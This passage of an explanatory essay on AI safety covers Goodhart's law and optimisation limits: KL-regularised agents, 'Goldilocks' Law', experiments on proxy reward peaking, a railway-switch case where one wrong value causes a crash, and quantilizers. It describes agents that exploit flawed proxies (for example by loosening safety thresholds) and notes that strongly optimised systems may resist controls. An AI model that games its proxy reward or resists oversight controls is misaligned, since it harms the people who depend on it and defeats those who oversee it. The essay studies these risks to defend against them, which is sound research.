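If a designer can't supply that much information, the alternative is to restrain the agent. In the model, the agent begins with a random mix of plans that look equally good to someone with no information. It then chooses new probabilities for the plans to maximise

λ × (expected proxy reward) − (KL divergence from the starting mix)

The KL divergence measures how much the new probabilities differ from the starting ones, and λ is the optimisation pressure. The agent multiplies each plan's starting probability by e^(λ × its proxy reward), then rescales the results to add up to 1.

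Suppose the grid agent has 1,000 plans (all numbers here are invented). 500 do nothing useful (proxy reward 0, true reward 0.5), 499 improve maintenance (proxy 1, true 0.9), and one loosens the safety thresholds (proxy 2, true −1).

| Optimisation pressure (λ) | Chance of a helpful plan | Chance of the disastrous plan | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.70 |
| 1 | 72.8% | 0.4% | 0.79 |
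| 2 | 86.9% | 1.3% | 0.83 |
| 4 | 88.7% | 9.7% | 0.71 |
| 6 | 55.2% | 44.6% | 0.05 |
| 8 | 14.3% | 85.7% | −0.73 |

Limiting the agent's capability here increases both its value and its safety. But the best limit doesn't depend only on average reward. Lowering λ from 2 to 1 reduces average reward by about 0.04 and cuts the chance of disaster by more than two-thirds, a trade-off that someone worried about irreversible harm might well accept.

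Marklund and colleagues call their general result "Goldilocks' Law". It assumes finitely many plans and outcomes, and that some plans in the starting mix have a chance of turning out better than others. Under these assumptions, however little information the designer can supply, there is a proxy that needs no more than that amount and a pressure above zero that together give an average true reward above V₀, and therefore above the safety threshold.

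The law is weaker than its name suggests. The proof uses a specially built proxy, a small multiple of the true reward plus random noise, and shows that true reward begins to rise as λ increases from zero. It doesn't show how far the reward rises or where it starts to fall. The proxy in the grid example has a systematic error instead, because counting outages favours loosening the thresholds. The theorem doesn't guarantee a useful gain with such a proxy.

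### Looking for the limit

Both models assume that an unrestrained optimiser eventually does as well as possible on its objective, and the catastrophes in both depend on that objective staying fixed. Real agents are less competent, and developers often revise what they train them to do. Marklund and colleagues note that developers commonly stop training early and then deploy a system that no longer learns. Such a system isn't explicitly maximising anything, and it is an open question whether it behaves as if it were. They also suggest that an agent could keep learning what people want while it works, which resembles the regular reviews in the earlier model.

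A more immediate problem for an operator using either model is that the peak appears only in the true reward. In the grid example, the average proxy reward rises in every row of the table.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how often a peak occurs. They created many small simulated environments, made proxies by blending the true reward with a random one, and gradually increased the optimisation pressure. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. A limit on optimisation would have helped in those cases, but in many of the others true reward kept rising, and a limit would only have reduced it. The share depends on how the researchers generated the proxies, so it is weak evidence of how often real objectives fail this way.

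They also derive a rule for stopping training before true reward falls, and a mathematical bound on how much value is lost by stopping early. Such a rule requires an estimate of how far the proxy is from the true reward, which is what an operator is least likely to know.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that strong optimisation plausibly makes true utility fall by default, possibly without limit, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a limit on optimisation as a matter of principle. It also warns that controls which block high-scoring behaviour give a strongly optimised system a reason to resist them. The experiments by Karwowski and colleagues don't support a general rule that strong optimisation lowers true utility, though their environments were far simpler than those a general-purpose system would face.

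A proxy can also be wrong and still be safe to maximise. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives a short proof that if the proxy misjudges every possible plan by at most ε, maximising it loses at most 2ε of true value, because the proxy can overrate the chosen plan by at most ε and underrate the best plan by at most ε. But the bound requires the error to be small on every possible plan, and an error that looks small on tested plans may be enormous on a plan that only a powerful optimiser would find.

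Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that a small error can be enough. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches.

| Setting of the switches | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

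The agent agrees with people about three of the four settings, but if it optimises hard enough it will cause the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that whenever people regard no state as perfect, a single wrong value can cause a catastrophe. With 20 switches there are more than a million settings, and a test would have to rule out an error in every one.

The requirement is looser if people would regard many states as perfect. If they would regard 100 of 1,000 states as perfect, a catastrophic proxy must misjudge at least 101, because it must underrate all the perfect states and overrate a terrible one. These results show that a catastrophic proxy could pass a test, but not that training is likely to produce one.

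Cross and colleagues also report that Neth (2026) found Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work insightful but criticised it for considering only proxies that ignore some attributes completely. A proxy could respond to every attribute and still be simpler than what people value. Cross and colleagues therefore extend the model to such proxies and find a condition under which some of them are catastrophic too.

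They recommend designs that limit optimisation, such as the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. Instead of taking the plan with the highest proxy reward, a quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction *q* of plans, ranked by that reward. With the 1,000 plans in the grid example, choosing from the top half gives an average true reward of 0.90 and a 0.2% chance of disaster, both better than with λ = 2. Choosing from the top tenth gives 0.88 and 1%, while always taking the top plan makes disaster certain.

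A quantilizer also lets the operator set the limit without knowing what is wrong with the proxy or how the agent will exploit it. Picking from the top share *q* of plans multiplies any plan's probability by at most 1/*q*. If ordinary plans lead to disaster once in 100,000 times, choosing from the top 1% keeps the risk to at most about 1 in 1,000 for each choice. The operator still has to estimate the rate for ordinary plans, which is hard when disasters are rare.

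The same arithmetic limits how useful the agent can be. If only one plan in a million would cure a disease, an agent choosing from the top 1% would have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking such a plan. The agent loses little usefulness when good plans are common, but almost all of it if it is needed to find plans that people would hardly ever think of.
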